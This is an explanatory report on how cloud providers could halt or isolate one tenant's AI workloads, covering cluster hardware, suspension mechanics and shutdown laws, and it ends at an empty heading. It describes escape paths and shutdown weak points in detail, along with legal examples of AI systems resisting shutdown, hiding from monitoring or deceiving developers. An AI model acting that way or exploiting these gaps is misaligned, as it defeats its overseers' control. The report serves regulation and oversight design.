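# Quarantining one tenant's workload in a shared AI cluster

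## Shared AI clusters and what quarantine means

A shared AI cluster is a large group of linked computers that one company operates and rents to several customers at once. The company is the provider, each customer is a tenant, and the other tenants on the same equipment are its neighbors. Much of the world's AI training and deployment happens on rented shared clusters, so a government that wanted to stop one developer's work would often have to go through the developer's provider. The provider would then quarantine that tenant, which means halting or cutting off everything the tenant is running while its neighbors' work continues. Whether a regulator could rely on quarantine depends largely on what the tenants share and how firmly the provider can divide it.

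### What a cluster contains

The basic unit is the node, a single server. Most of its computing power comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A node often holds eight. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide to building a rental cluster, uses 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in 128 such servers as its standard case, and a Cisco reference design for the newer B300 chip also has eight GPUs per server. In the rack-sized systems described in NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a blueprint for cloud companies, each rack has 18 trays of four GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct high-speed connection, joins all 72 into one NVLink domain. Sixteen racks make a block of 1,152 GPUs, and a data center can hold 64 blocks, or nearly 74,000 GPUs.

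The frontend network links the nodes to users, storage and the internet. The backend network links accelerators in different nodes to one another, so that thousands can work on one model. The backend is far faster. In Patel and Nishball's cluster, each GPU gets 400 gigabits per second on the backend and 25 to 50 on the frontend. Only the provider can use the third, slower management network, which lets it reinstall operating systems, read temperatures and control servers from outside.

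Storage servers, usually on the frontend network, hold the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model that let an interrupted run resume.

The control plane is the software that providers and tenants use to create, schedule and stop workloads. A workload is any computing task on particular hardware, such as training a model or using a finished one to answer users' requests. As NVIDIA's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service* describes it, the provider's control plane starts, stops and terminates machines, checks who may use them, enforces quotas and wipes machines between tenants. Tenants usually run their own scheduler on top. Patel and Nishball estimate that 70% of neocloud users want a scheduler called Slurm and 20% want Kubernetes, which manages containers. A stop command can therefore come from either the provider's control plane or the tenant's scheduler.

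Providers share clusters because idle accelerators lose money. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) write in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that a single NVIDIA Blackwell GPU costs more than the average car. Patel and Nishball estimate that an H100 server and its portion of the network cost about $283,000, even after trimming the design. Few customers want a whole cluster for years, and unless one does, Patel and Nishball expect several to use it at once. NVIDIA argues that putting several tenants on one physical server also reduces idle time and lowers the cost for each tenant.

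### Four degrees of sharing

At the lowest level of sharing, each tenant has whole nodes to itself and shares only the networks, the storage and the provider's control plane. The tenant often rents bare metal, with no provider software running between it and the hardware. Patel and Nishball describe one customer per server as the normal arrangement for H100s and think that subdividing nodes is not worth a provider's time. In a rack-sized system, tenants are less separate because those with trays in the same rack also share its NVLink switches.

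NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide* uses the term concurrent multitenancy for having more than one tenant active on the same physical server. One way to do this is with virtual machines (VMs), simulated computers that each run their own operating system while software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. The hypervisor can give each VM one or more entire GPUs. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* still rates this arrangement as inherently less secure than one tenant per node, and advises providers to put only one tenant on each node where they can.

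A container is a packaged program that shares the host's operating system kernel, the core of the system, with every other container on the machine. NVIDIA warns that the boundary between containers may be weaker than the one a hypervisor provides. Red Hat, which sells software for running such platforms, points out that updating a driver for one tenant updates it for every tenant sharing the kernel. Rebooting the machine to stop one container would also stop all the others.

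The closest sharing happens inside a single GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides the chip into as many as seven hardware partitions, each with its own memory and computing units, although they all depend on one driver. Another method, time-slicing, lets workloads take turns on the chip, but Red Hat cautions that full isolation can't be guaranteed. Providers also combine these arrangements, such as by running a container inside a VM or giving a VM only part of a GPU.

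Large AI developers mostly use clusters on which the provider runs little software. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, rent bare metal clusters from neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators) and generally allow the provider only read-only access to their systems. This protects the lab from its provider, but it also leaves the provider with little or no software inside the node that could stop a job, so the provider must use the power supply and the networks instead.

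Smaller customers get less hardware and share it with more tenants. NVIDIA expects VMs to suit the majority of computing needs because they cost less than bare metal. Red Hat recommends GPU partitions for inference (running finished models) and time-slicing for development work. The largest training runs are therefore likely to have nodes to themselves, while a stolen model small enough for one GPU could be running on the same hardware as another tenant's work.

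Large developers also rarely rely on a single provider. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the company's own software for distributing workloads among different clouds and chips. A quarantine at one provider would leave its workloads at the others running. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centers that partners will manage on its behalf, and where a data center has only one tenant, a quarantine has no other tenants to protect.

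### The two requirements

Quarantine must stop every workload of the target tenant or cut off every means those workloads have of reaching anything else. It must also keep other tenants' workloads running, without lost jobs or a serious slowdown. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since an operator could cut power to the building to stop the target, or do nothing to keep the other tenants running.

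Quarantine targets a tenant rather than a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role compute providers could play in AI regulation, distinguishes between cutting off an account and cutting off a particular model. Providers routinely cut off accounts. To cut off a model, they would have to know which model a customer is running, and they generally cannot tell without looking at the customer's code or data. The paper also mentions a milder step, turning off only the workload of concern, but quarantine covers everything the tenant has, including forgotten test machines and unused credentials, because a tenant with a working account can start again.

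The tenant's own customers do not count as neighbors. If the target sells a chatbot, the quarantine has still worked even though the chatbot's users lose access. A reseller that rents nodes and rents them out again is one tenant in its provider's records, so quarantining that tenant also stops all of the reseller's customers, including those with no connection to the order. The reseller may be the only party able to stop just the customers the order concerns.

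A provider that can't isolate one tenant's workload has to stop the whole cluster. If the target holds 16 of the nodes in Patel and Nishball's 128-node cluster, a full shutdown also stops 112 nodes that no order covers. The neocloud CoreWeave writes in *Building for What's Next* that a single interruption can reset days of training progress, and that healthcare tools are among the products that depend on steady inference. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock market filing, which says Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, about $41 million a day, for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. In May 2026 SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. If SpaceX had to close both sites to carry out an order against another tenant, Anthropic's workloads there and the training of Grok 5 would stop too.

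Regulators have their own reason to want a quarantine that affects only the targeted tenant. An official who knows that an order will also take down a hospital's software will probably wait for stronger evidence before signing it, and in an emergency that delay could matter more than the damage to other tenants.

### Halting and isolating

Halting a workload means stopping its computation. A provider usually has several ways to do this, and only one has to work on any given node. It can terminate the VM through the control plane. It can delete the node or switch it off with a software command, which NVIDIA's *Compute and Network Provisioning* requires cloud partners to offer. It can also cut the server's power over the management network or send a technician to unplug it.

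Isolating a workload means cutting every path by which it can reach anything else, while leaving it running or frozen in memory. A single path left open is enough to defeat the isolation. The paths include the frontend and backend networks, NVLink, storage and the tenant's access to the control plane. In their audits, Nanos and colleagues also look for leaks through the management network and through monitoring dashboards that several tenants use. Where tenants share a chip, there may also be covert channels, which let two programs signal to each other through small changes in the hardware's speed, without a network connection.

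Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let a provider have three ways to halt a node, each of which fails one time in ten, independently of the others. All three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

so the halt works 99.9% of the time. Now let the same provider isolate a node with six paths, and close each path successfully nine times in ten. The chance that all six are closed is

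0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

To match the halt's 99.9%, the provider would have to close each path about 99.98% of the time.

Assuming that stop commands fail independently makes halting look more reliable than it is. Two commands that pass through the same control plane will both fail if it goes down or an intruder takes it over. A halt also has to reach every node the tenant holds. This is easier for a training run, because the accelerators constantly exchange results and losing a few nodes usually stalls the others. A finished model can answer requests from a single node, so the halt fails if it misses even one.

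Halting a workload leaves everything in storage, including the checkpoints and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). A tenant whose credentials still work can load these onto new machines, so a lasting halt also requires locking the account. Cutting the power erases the accelerators' memory, which investigators may need and which isolation would preserve.

Which of the two an order calls for depends on where the danger lies. A government might want to stop a training run, for example, because it exceeds a legal limit on computing power or because the resulting model could be hazardous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes the power to restrict training among the capacities that authorities may need. The harm would come mostly from a model that does not exist yet, so a halt is enough if the tenant cannot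 resume from a checkpoint. A halt is also reversible. If the government later approves the run, the tenant loses the idle time and any work done since the last checkpoint.

A stolen or misbehaving model is harder to handle. Barnett and colleagues give the examples of an AI system operating outside anyone's control and one that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack; *Governing Through the Cloud* adds a system that spreads like a computer worm. In these cases the system is already doing harm through the network, and a copy of the model may escape the same way. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while such a system remains inside data centers, but doubt that it is feasible once copies have spread widely across personal computers. The provider needs to isolate the workload, which blocks the escape and preserves evidence of how the model got there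 and what it did. But the provider would have to close every path out within minutes, possibly while the software searches for one that is still open. A provider that cannot confirm the isolation should halt the workload at once and accept the loss of evidence.

The last case is a customer barred by law, for instance one that has come under sanctions or failed to get a required license. Its workloads may be ordinary, and the provider doesn't need to act within minutes. It can halt them in an orderly way and close the account, so isolating them while they run would add little. The law may forbid the provider both to hand over the customer's stored data and to destroy it. Until someone decides what to do with the data, the provider has to keep it and block all access to it.

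## What laws and proposals ask of compute providers

In 2024 California nearly required cloud providers to be able to stop a single tenant. Its legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. None of the main American bills since then has put the same duty on cloud providers.

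### California's SB 1047

Most of SB 1047 concerned developers, but section 22604 applied to anyone operating a large enough computing cluster. The provider would have needed written procedures for checking who a customer was, how it paid and whether it planned to train a very large model. It would also have had to log the internet addresses the customer used to manage its machines. Finally, it would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

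The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. The backend network in Patel and Nishball's cluster, with 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, easily passes the network test. The number of GPUs needed to pass the computing test depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number, because a GPU works faster with fewer bits. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the number of H100s needed is

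10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000.

The table repeats the calculation for other precisions and for the newer Blackwell GPUs in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, using rounded versions of NVIDIA's peak speeds.

| Precision | H100s needed | Blackwell GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 10,000 |

SB 1047 didn't say which precision to use. NVIDIA also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which half of the numbers are zeros, and using those speeds would halve every figure in the table. A provider with 15,000 Blackwell GPUs could therefore have disagreed with the state about whether the law applied to it. Patel and Nishball's 1,024 H100s would have been exempt under any interpretation.

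President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same two numbers in 2023 as its threshold for which clusters providers had to report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Even on a large enough cluster, the duties applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A cluster that only just qualified, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform that many operations. Someone running a stolen model on a single node would use far less computing power, so the duties would not have required the provider to be able to stop them. A shutdown built for the largest tenants also might not have worked on small tenants that share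 a node.

SB 1047 also left unclear what the shutdown had to include. It defined "full shutdown" for developers, as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and any derivatives the developer controls. Section 22604 then applied the phrase to a customer's "resources". If a customer had used its share of the cluster to train ten smaller models, none would have been a covered model, and a court would have had to decide whether the provider must be able to stop them. On either reading, the bill required a halt and did not mention isolation. It did not cover the tenant's checkpoints or credentials, so the tenant could have resumed elsewhere.

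Section 22604 set no time limit for a shutdown beyond the word "promptly." It did not require a provider to test its shutdown or show anyone that it worked, and it gave no official the power to order one, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a provider that broke the law. The section did not mention other tenants, so a provider that could stop one tenant only by switching off the whole cluster would arguably have complied. Developers, but not providers, had to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, and that clause was about people who depend on the model rather than other tenants of the cluster.

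A provider's first violation could have cost it up to $50,000, less than a fifth of Patel and Nishball's estimate for one H100 server. Later violations could have cost up to $100,000 each, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $10 million every six hours. The bill allowed higher penalties for violations that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, but it did not specify whether a provider could incur them. A provider would have lost much more if one large customer left than it would have from the fine for an ordinary violation.

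### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more detailed about how a stop should work. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to require the companies the bill covers to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down completely.

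Those companies would also need to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that they or the department consider a risk. The account here is one with an AI service, such as that of a business sending requests to a chatbot company's model, rather than a tenant's account with its cloud provider. Suspending it resembles quarantine in that everyone else could carry on using the model, but it doesn't affect the machines that run the model.

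The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, scaled to the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the model's responses, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department would have to weigh the risk of any of these steps disrupting critical infrastructure.

An emergency order could follow only after the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), warn operators and users, and confirm that it had carried out the order,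 all "as soon as practicable". The department would then have to verify compliance itself through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The larger fine is about half of what Anthropic pays SpaceX daily, so it might well change a company's behavior. But under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency could therefore escape a fine by repairing it a few weeks later, which gives the company little reason to find the fault beforehand.

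### Whether the act covers companies that only rent out machines

The bill's duties fall on a "covered entity", which must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and make that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices.

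A company that only rents out bare metal appears to fail every part. It operates the servers, but its tenant operates the model, and the public reaches the model through the tenant's service. The provider earns its money from renting out machines. A lawyer could argue that a cluster running a model is "a system that incorporates such technology", and that rent from an AI company is revenue from AI. Even if a court agreed, the bill only requires each company to be able to stop its own covered technology. If SpaceX's Grok met the revenue test, for example, SpaceX would need a way to stop Grok, but not Anthropic's models in the same data centers.

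*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities can interrupt AI systems, also concludes that the bill's orders would not go to compute providers. The sponsors seem to have intended this, since Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty on developers. A cloud company that sells access to a model through its own hosted service could still be covered for that service if it earned enough from it.

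The department would have to update by rule which entities and technologies the law covers, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It could try to add cloud providers without going back to Congress, but it would also need to rewrite the duties, because a provider with no software on a tenant's nodes can only "stop inference" by stopping the machines.

Leaving compute providers out of the bill matters most when someone steals a model. The thief will not have $500 million in revenue and so is not a covered entity. The developer may be one, but it has no control over the machines running the stolen copy. The company renting out those machines could stop the copy, but the bill does not require it to have the ability to do so.

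As of late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. If it isn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. But President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

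### Other laws and bills

Perez surveyed 40 sets of rules on AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None of those in force covers the servers a system runs on, their chips or their power supply. The survey leaves out laws not specifically about AI, some of which can force a company to cut off customers, as the export-control order to Anthropic in June 2026 did.

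California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Neither law creates a customer-level stop, and Perez points out that neither gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

Judging by King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, Senator Mark Warner's two bills of July 2026 would not require compute providers to be able to switch off a customer either. S.5061 would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for developers that refuse, but the agency could not block the release. S.5054 covers data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, but they would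 have to answer questions about water, electricity and backup generators, not about whether they can switch off a customer.

A state could still try to revive the duty in section 22604, unless Congress prevents it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would as introduced bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown duty on cloud providers does not appear to fit any of those categories.

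In the European Union, the AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops an AI system, rather than a cloud company. High-risk systems must have a stop button or an equivalent procedure, and whoever deploys such a system must suspend its use if they find that it presents a risk. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All of these duties fall on the people who make or use the system. Perez found no binding AI statute in the United Kingdom as of July 2026. The EU's NIS2 directive and Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations are general cybersecurity rules that do apply to cloud companies, but they cover securing the company's own service and reporting serious incidents.

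The survey's most exact rule for stopping one customer is in a 2024 technical document that Chinese officials use to assess AI services. It requires a service to suspend any user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. A regulator could test compliance in an afternoon. But like the account suspension in the AI Kill Switch Act, the rule applies to chatbot users and leaves the hardware running.

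### The case for making providers enforce the rules

*Governing Through the Cloud* makes the main argument for giving this job to providers. Developing and running the most capable models takes thousands of accelerators, and few companies operate that many, so a government would deal with far fewer firms than if it supervised every AI company directly. Providers know who pays for the machines, and they can refuse access because they control the data centers. Governments already rely on private companies in this way, requiring banks to block illicit transfers and airlines to refuse to board certain passengers.

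Under the paper's proposals, a provider could refuse to host a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. It could also slow a customer's access while officials investigated, switch off a single workload, or cut the customer off entirely. The provider could act on information from law enforcement, so it would not need to detect violations itself.

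Some evidence suggests that infrastructure providers can stop AI systems that cause harm. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and resolved their disagreements under fixed rules. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, something stopped the system in 241. Infrastructure providers cut off the system in 34 of those, and a technical stop built into the system worked in 32. In another 632 incidents, a stop would have been possible but something it required was missing. In 506 of these, the missing element was the legal authority to require a stop.

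A law requiring providers to act would fill that gap in legal authority. But of the 35 such cases involving systems that act with little supervision, 30 lacked the technical means to stop the system and only five lacked the legal authority. The sample is small, and more than half of the 30 were vehicles or robots, so it is weak evidence about software in a data center. It is still a reason not to assume that a provider with the authority to stop a dangerous system will be technically able to.

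*Governing Through the Cloud* does not settle that question, because it treats the ability to deny access as a result of controlling the building. On bare metal, that may mean controlling only the power and the network cables. Most of the paper's technical analysis is about how to work out what customers are doing, and it describes its proposal as a conceptual model rather than a policy ready to implement.

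The most common objection is that customers can go elsewhere. The paper accepts that its scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since a developer could otherwise move to one with weaker rules. It would apply the same duties to developers that own their data centers, so that they could not avoid those duties by claiming not to be customers. However, these developers would have to carry out orders against themselves, with no outside provider to make sure they complied.

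Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can also split its computing across several providers or countries, and that software for recognizing AI training becomes less accurate when the training is spread out. Ansari proposes standardizing reporting so that officials can add up all the computing a customer uses.

Training a large model is harder to split than running one. According to the paper, training still requires chips in the same place, so a halt at one site could end a run. Copies of a finished model can answer requests from anywhere. To stop Anthropic's models, for example, a government would need to send simultaneous orders to all four of the company's cloud providers. If each provider had an independent 99% chance of carrying out its quarantine, all four would succeed about 96% of the time.

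These objections are strongest over months, when a company has time to sign a contract abroad or build a data center. They matter less in the first hours of an emergency, when the workload is already running on known machines that only the tenant and the provider can reach. Such emergencies alone could justify a law requiring providers to be able to quarantine a tenant, even if the law could not keep a determined developer from starting again elsewhere.

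### Five conditions a regulator could test

None of these texts sets a standard that a provider could clearly pass or fail. Their wording does suggest five things to measure.

1. Scope: given a customer's legal name, the provider can find every account, machine and stored file that the customer controls. SB 1047 covered only resources used for models, which would leave a tenant's other machines running. A regulator could have the customer start harmless workloads under several accounts and count how many the provider misses.

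2. Speed: a set number of minutes passes, at most, between the provider receiving a genuine order and the last workload stopping. This would replace "promptly" and "as soon as practicable". The number should depend on the danger. On a cluster at SB 1047's threshold, an hour's delay lets a training run of 10²⁶ operations advance by at most 0.36%. But a server in Patel and Nishball's cluster has 200 to 400 gigabits per second of frontend capacity, so a stolen model of one terabyte could leave it in 20 to 40 seconds if the rest of the route kept up.

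3. Completeness: after a halt, none of the tenant's accelerators is computing and none of its credentials can start a new machine. After an isolation, no data leaves by any path. The AI Kill Switch Act adds that the weights and telemetry must survive, so a provider that wiped the tenant's storage to be safe would fail.

4. Effect on neighbors: no neighbor loses a job, and any slowdown stays below a stated limit. The two bills say nothing about this. Perez does, proposing emergency orders to compute providers that would name the activity to stop and "limit disruption to other users". A regulator could record the neighbors' failed jobs and running speeds during a quarantine and compare them with an ordinary hour.

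5. Confirmation: the provider can prove the result to someone who does not trust it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to confirm that it had obeyed and the government to verify this, whether by audit or by other means. The proof should not come only from the software that issued the stop command, because a control plane may list a node as off while it is still running. Power readings from the management network would be a separate check.

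## Separating and stopping a tenant's machines and accelerators

Cloud providers routinely suspend customers, mostly over unpaid bills. Some suspensions shut down the customer's machines, but others only prevent the customer from starting more, so a regulator can't infer from this practice that providers already know how to quarantine a customer.

### Accounts, credentials and quotas

The control plane checks a tenant's credentials and quota when the tenant asks for a machine. Once the machine is running, its programs need no further permission to keep computing. If a provider locks the account, the tenant can't request anything new, but its jobs stop only if the provider's software also shuts down the machines.

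Some Google Cloud suspensions shut down running machines, while another only blocks new ones. Suspending a project, the unit that groups a customer's machines and data, shuts down everything running in it. Suspending a billing account does the same to every resource billed to it. Companies that resell Google's cloud have a weaker command, which Google Cloud says stops a customer from creating new virtual machines "without completely interrupting their active services". A reseller ordered to suspend a customer could use this command and truthfully report that it had suspended them, while a dangerous model kept running.

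Disabling one person's login may do even less. Google suspends a project if it disables the account of the project's only owner, but a project with another active owner keeps running. Google advises customers to have more than one owner for that reason. An order that names a person or a login could therefore leave the machines running.

Suspending a tenant also affects its stored data, which may conflict with an order to preserve that data. Disabling a customer's subscription on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, shuts down its VMs and makes its storage read-only, but Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* notes that the customer can still retrieve or delete resources. A tenant under investigation might use this access to destroy evidence or copy a model's weights. Among neoclouds, Nebius deletes a suspended tenant's resources and data after 30 days, and Lambda has warned customers that it may delete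 a suspended account's files without notice. These rules make sense for unpaid bills, but a provider ordered to preserve weights and telemetry, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, would have to override them.

Closing an account can also be slow. A customer who closes an Amazon Web Services account should receive a confirmation email within minutes, but Amazon's *Close an Amazon Web Services account* warns that the closure can take several hours to reach every region and service. The email therefore does not prove that the machines have stopped. Amazon's staff may have faster methods in an emergency.

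Revoking a tenant's credentials may also leave a running job able to read and write storage, because cloud services often issue temporary tokens that remain valid for minutes or hours. The provider has to make each service reject existing tokens as well as stop issuing new ones. Cutting the tenant's quota to zero prevents it from starting more jobs but usually doesn't affect those already running.

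Kubernetes continually compares the running containers with those the tenant requested and replaces any that are missing. If a provider kills a container, Kubernetes may start another within seconds. If the provider shuts down the tenant's Kubernetes control plane instead, the containers already on the nodes keep running. To halt the workload, the provider has to stop the running containers and also prevent Kubernetes from replacing them.

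Stopping one tenant's machines is easier when each tenant has its own Kubernetes control plane. If tenants share one, the provider must pick out the target's jobs from everyone else's, and it can't switch off the control plane without disrupting the other tenants. NVIDIA advises providers never to share a Kubernetes cluster between tenants who can send it commands, although several tenants' control planes can run in separate VMs on the same server. It also requires each worker VM, which runs jobs, to belong to exactly one tenant. The provider can then terminate all of the target's VMs without knowing what is inside them.

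Tenants with separate control planes can still share machines. In NVIDIA's tutorial *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure*, three teams each have their own control plane and see only their own jobs, but all three jobs run on one GPU. To stop one team, the operator would have to delete its containers from the underlying cluster, because switching off the machine would stop all three teams. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement only for teams that trust each other and suggests private nodes for everyone else.

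Before terminating the tenant's machines, the provider should lock the account and reject its tokens, so that neither the tenant nor its software can request replacements. After terminating the machines, it should check that no new ones have appeared.

### Virtual machines

A hypervisor decides which parts of the server's memory each VM can use. The main processor enforces those limits, but a GPU can read and write the server's memory without going through the processor. Unless another safeguard restricts the GPU, a tenant could use it to read another tenant's data.

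The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware between the devices and the memory. For each device, it holds a table of the addresses the device may reach, and it blocks requests for any others. When a hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one VM, an arrangement called passthrough, it fills in the GPU's table so that the GPU can reach only that VM's memory. Red Hat cautions that the IOMMU does not separate GPUs joined by a direct link such as NVLink, which needs its own controls.

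To destroy a VM, the hypervisor stops running its virtual processors, frees its memory and takes back the GPU. This doesn't require the tenant's operating system to do anything, but cloud commands often start by sending it a shutdown request. AWS's *How instance termination works* describes a signal equivalent to pressing the power button, after which the operating system stops its services and may run the tenant's shutdown scripts. This gives ordinary customers time to save their work, but a hostile tenant could use it to erase files or send data out.

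A VM can also get stuck while shutting down. In *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance termination issues*, AWS offers forced termination and tells customers to ask for help if the VM still hasn't terminated after several hours. AWS doesn't say how often this happens, and its own engineers can probably intervene more directly than a customer can. For an emergency order, the provider should force termination from the start, and a regulator should measure how long the forced method takes.

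The provider can instead pause a VM, which keeps its contents in memory for investigators. The hypervisor stops the virtual processors, but a passthrough GPU continues with whatever work it has already received. Most AI jobs would soon stall because the processor has to keep sending the GPU new work, but a programmer can write GPU code that loops on its own. Backend network cards can also let other nodes read a machine's memory without involving its processor, so a paused VM is not isolated until the provider also cuts its network connections.

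Saving the paused VM to disk, so that the provider can reuse the hardware, is harder still. A node with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has

8 × 80 = 640 gigabytes

of GPU memory. At the 200 to 400 gigabits per second that Patel and Nishball's servers have on the frontend, copying it would take only 13 to 26 seconds. The difficulty is getting access to it. The GPU also holds half-finished calculations and queues of pending work, and the driver that could save them is inside the tenant's operating system, which the provider does not control. Without the tenant's help, the provider generally has to choose between leaving the node paused and idle, or destroying the VM and losing what was on the GPU.

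Destroying a VM can lose other data too. AWS customers can't recover a terminated machine, although separate storage volumes may survive. Google Cloud says VMs with local solid-state drives can't restart after a billing shutdown. An investigator who wants the contents of a local drive must therefore request them before the provider halts the VM.

If every command to the VM fails, the provider can switch off the whole server. This is safe for other tenants only if none of them are using that server. NVIDIA recommends that providers be able to assign servers to either a single-tenant pool or a shared one, so a provider could put customers it considers risky on dedicated servers in advance.

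### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon's Nitro System shows how a hyperscaler can keep the means of stopping a VM out of the tenant's reach. Separate cards with their own processors do much of a hypervisor's usual work, such as networking and storage, leaving a small hypervisor that mainly divides up the processor and memory. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, this hypervisor has no networking software and waits for instructions from a card called the Nitro Controller. If it tried to start communicating with another component, AWS would treat that as a sign of a fault or a break-in.

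A tenant that escaped from its VM into the hypervisor would still not control the card that issues the stop command. AWS states that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to these servers or read a VM's memory, and that maintenance engineers must use a small set of audited commands that cannot reach customer data. Amazon can therefore stop a VM but cannot look inside it first to check that it is the right one.

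In a presentation, AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed AWS's claims about Nitro, and describes newer work as a mathematical proof of correctness. This is good evidence that Nitro keeps tenants apart and operators out, but weaker evidence about quarantine, which also depends on AWS's records listing every machine the tenant holds and on the stop command reaching all of them.

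### Bare metal

Because the provider runs no hypervisor on a bare metal server, it stops the machine through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that can switch the power on and off. The BMC has its own connection to the management network and works even if the main operating system has crashed. On Amazon's bare metal servers, the Nitro Controller stops or resets the server through a private connection to the BMC and a security chip.

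A BMC can usually either send the operating system a shutdown request or cut the power immediately. A tenant can ignore the request, so a provider that needs certainty has to cut the power. AWS's bare metal servers with x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD, don't support such requests. Customers can lose unsaved work as a result, but a hostile tenant gets no warning from its operating system.

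The provider can also force a reinstallation by setting the node to start from the provider's network instead of its own drive, restarting it, and loading a clean operating system. This takes longer than cutting the power and may overwrite evidence, so it is better for returning the node to service than for stopping it in an emergency. Until the node is reinstalled, the provider must keep the tenant's account locked, or the tenant may be able to switch the node back on.

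On many servers, an administrator of the main operating system can send commands to the BMC from inside the machine, and a bare metal tenant has that administrator access. Unless the provider blocks this connection, the tenant might change the BMC's passwords or install altered software on it, and the provider could lose the ability to turn the machine off remotely. A private connection like Amazon's is meant to prevent this.

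If the BMC fails, the provider can cut power at the rack. Many racks have power strips with outlets that an operator can switch off one at a time, so other tenants' servers stay on. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks instead power all their trays through a shared metal bar. Cutting power to the bar would stop every tenant in the rack, so a technician might have to pull out the target's trays by hand.

Ordinary eight-GPU servers are probably easiest to halt when they are rented as bare metal. The provider can cut a server's power without the tenant's cooperation, which stops all computation on it and affects no other tenant, since none share the node. But because the provider has no software inside the node, it is hard to freeze a workload for investigators or to stop one job while leaving the tenant's others running.

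### Sharing one GPU

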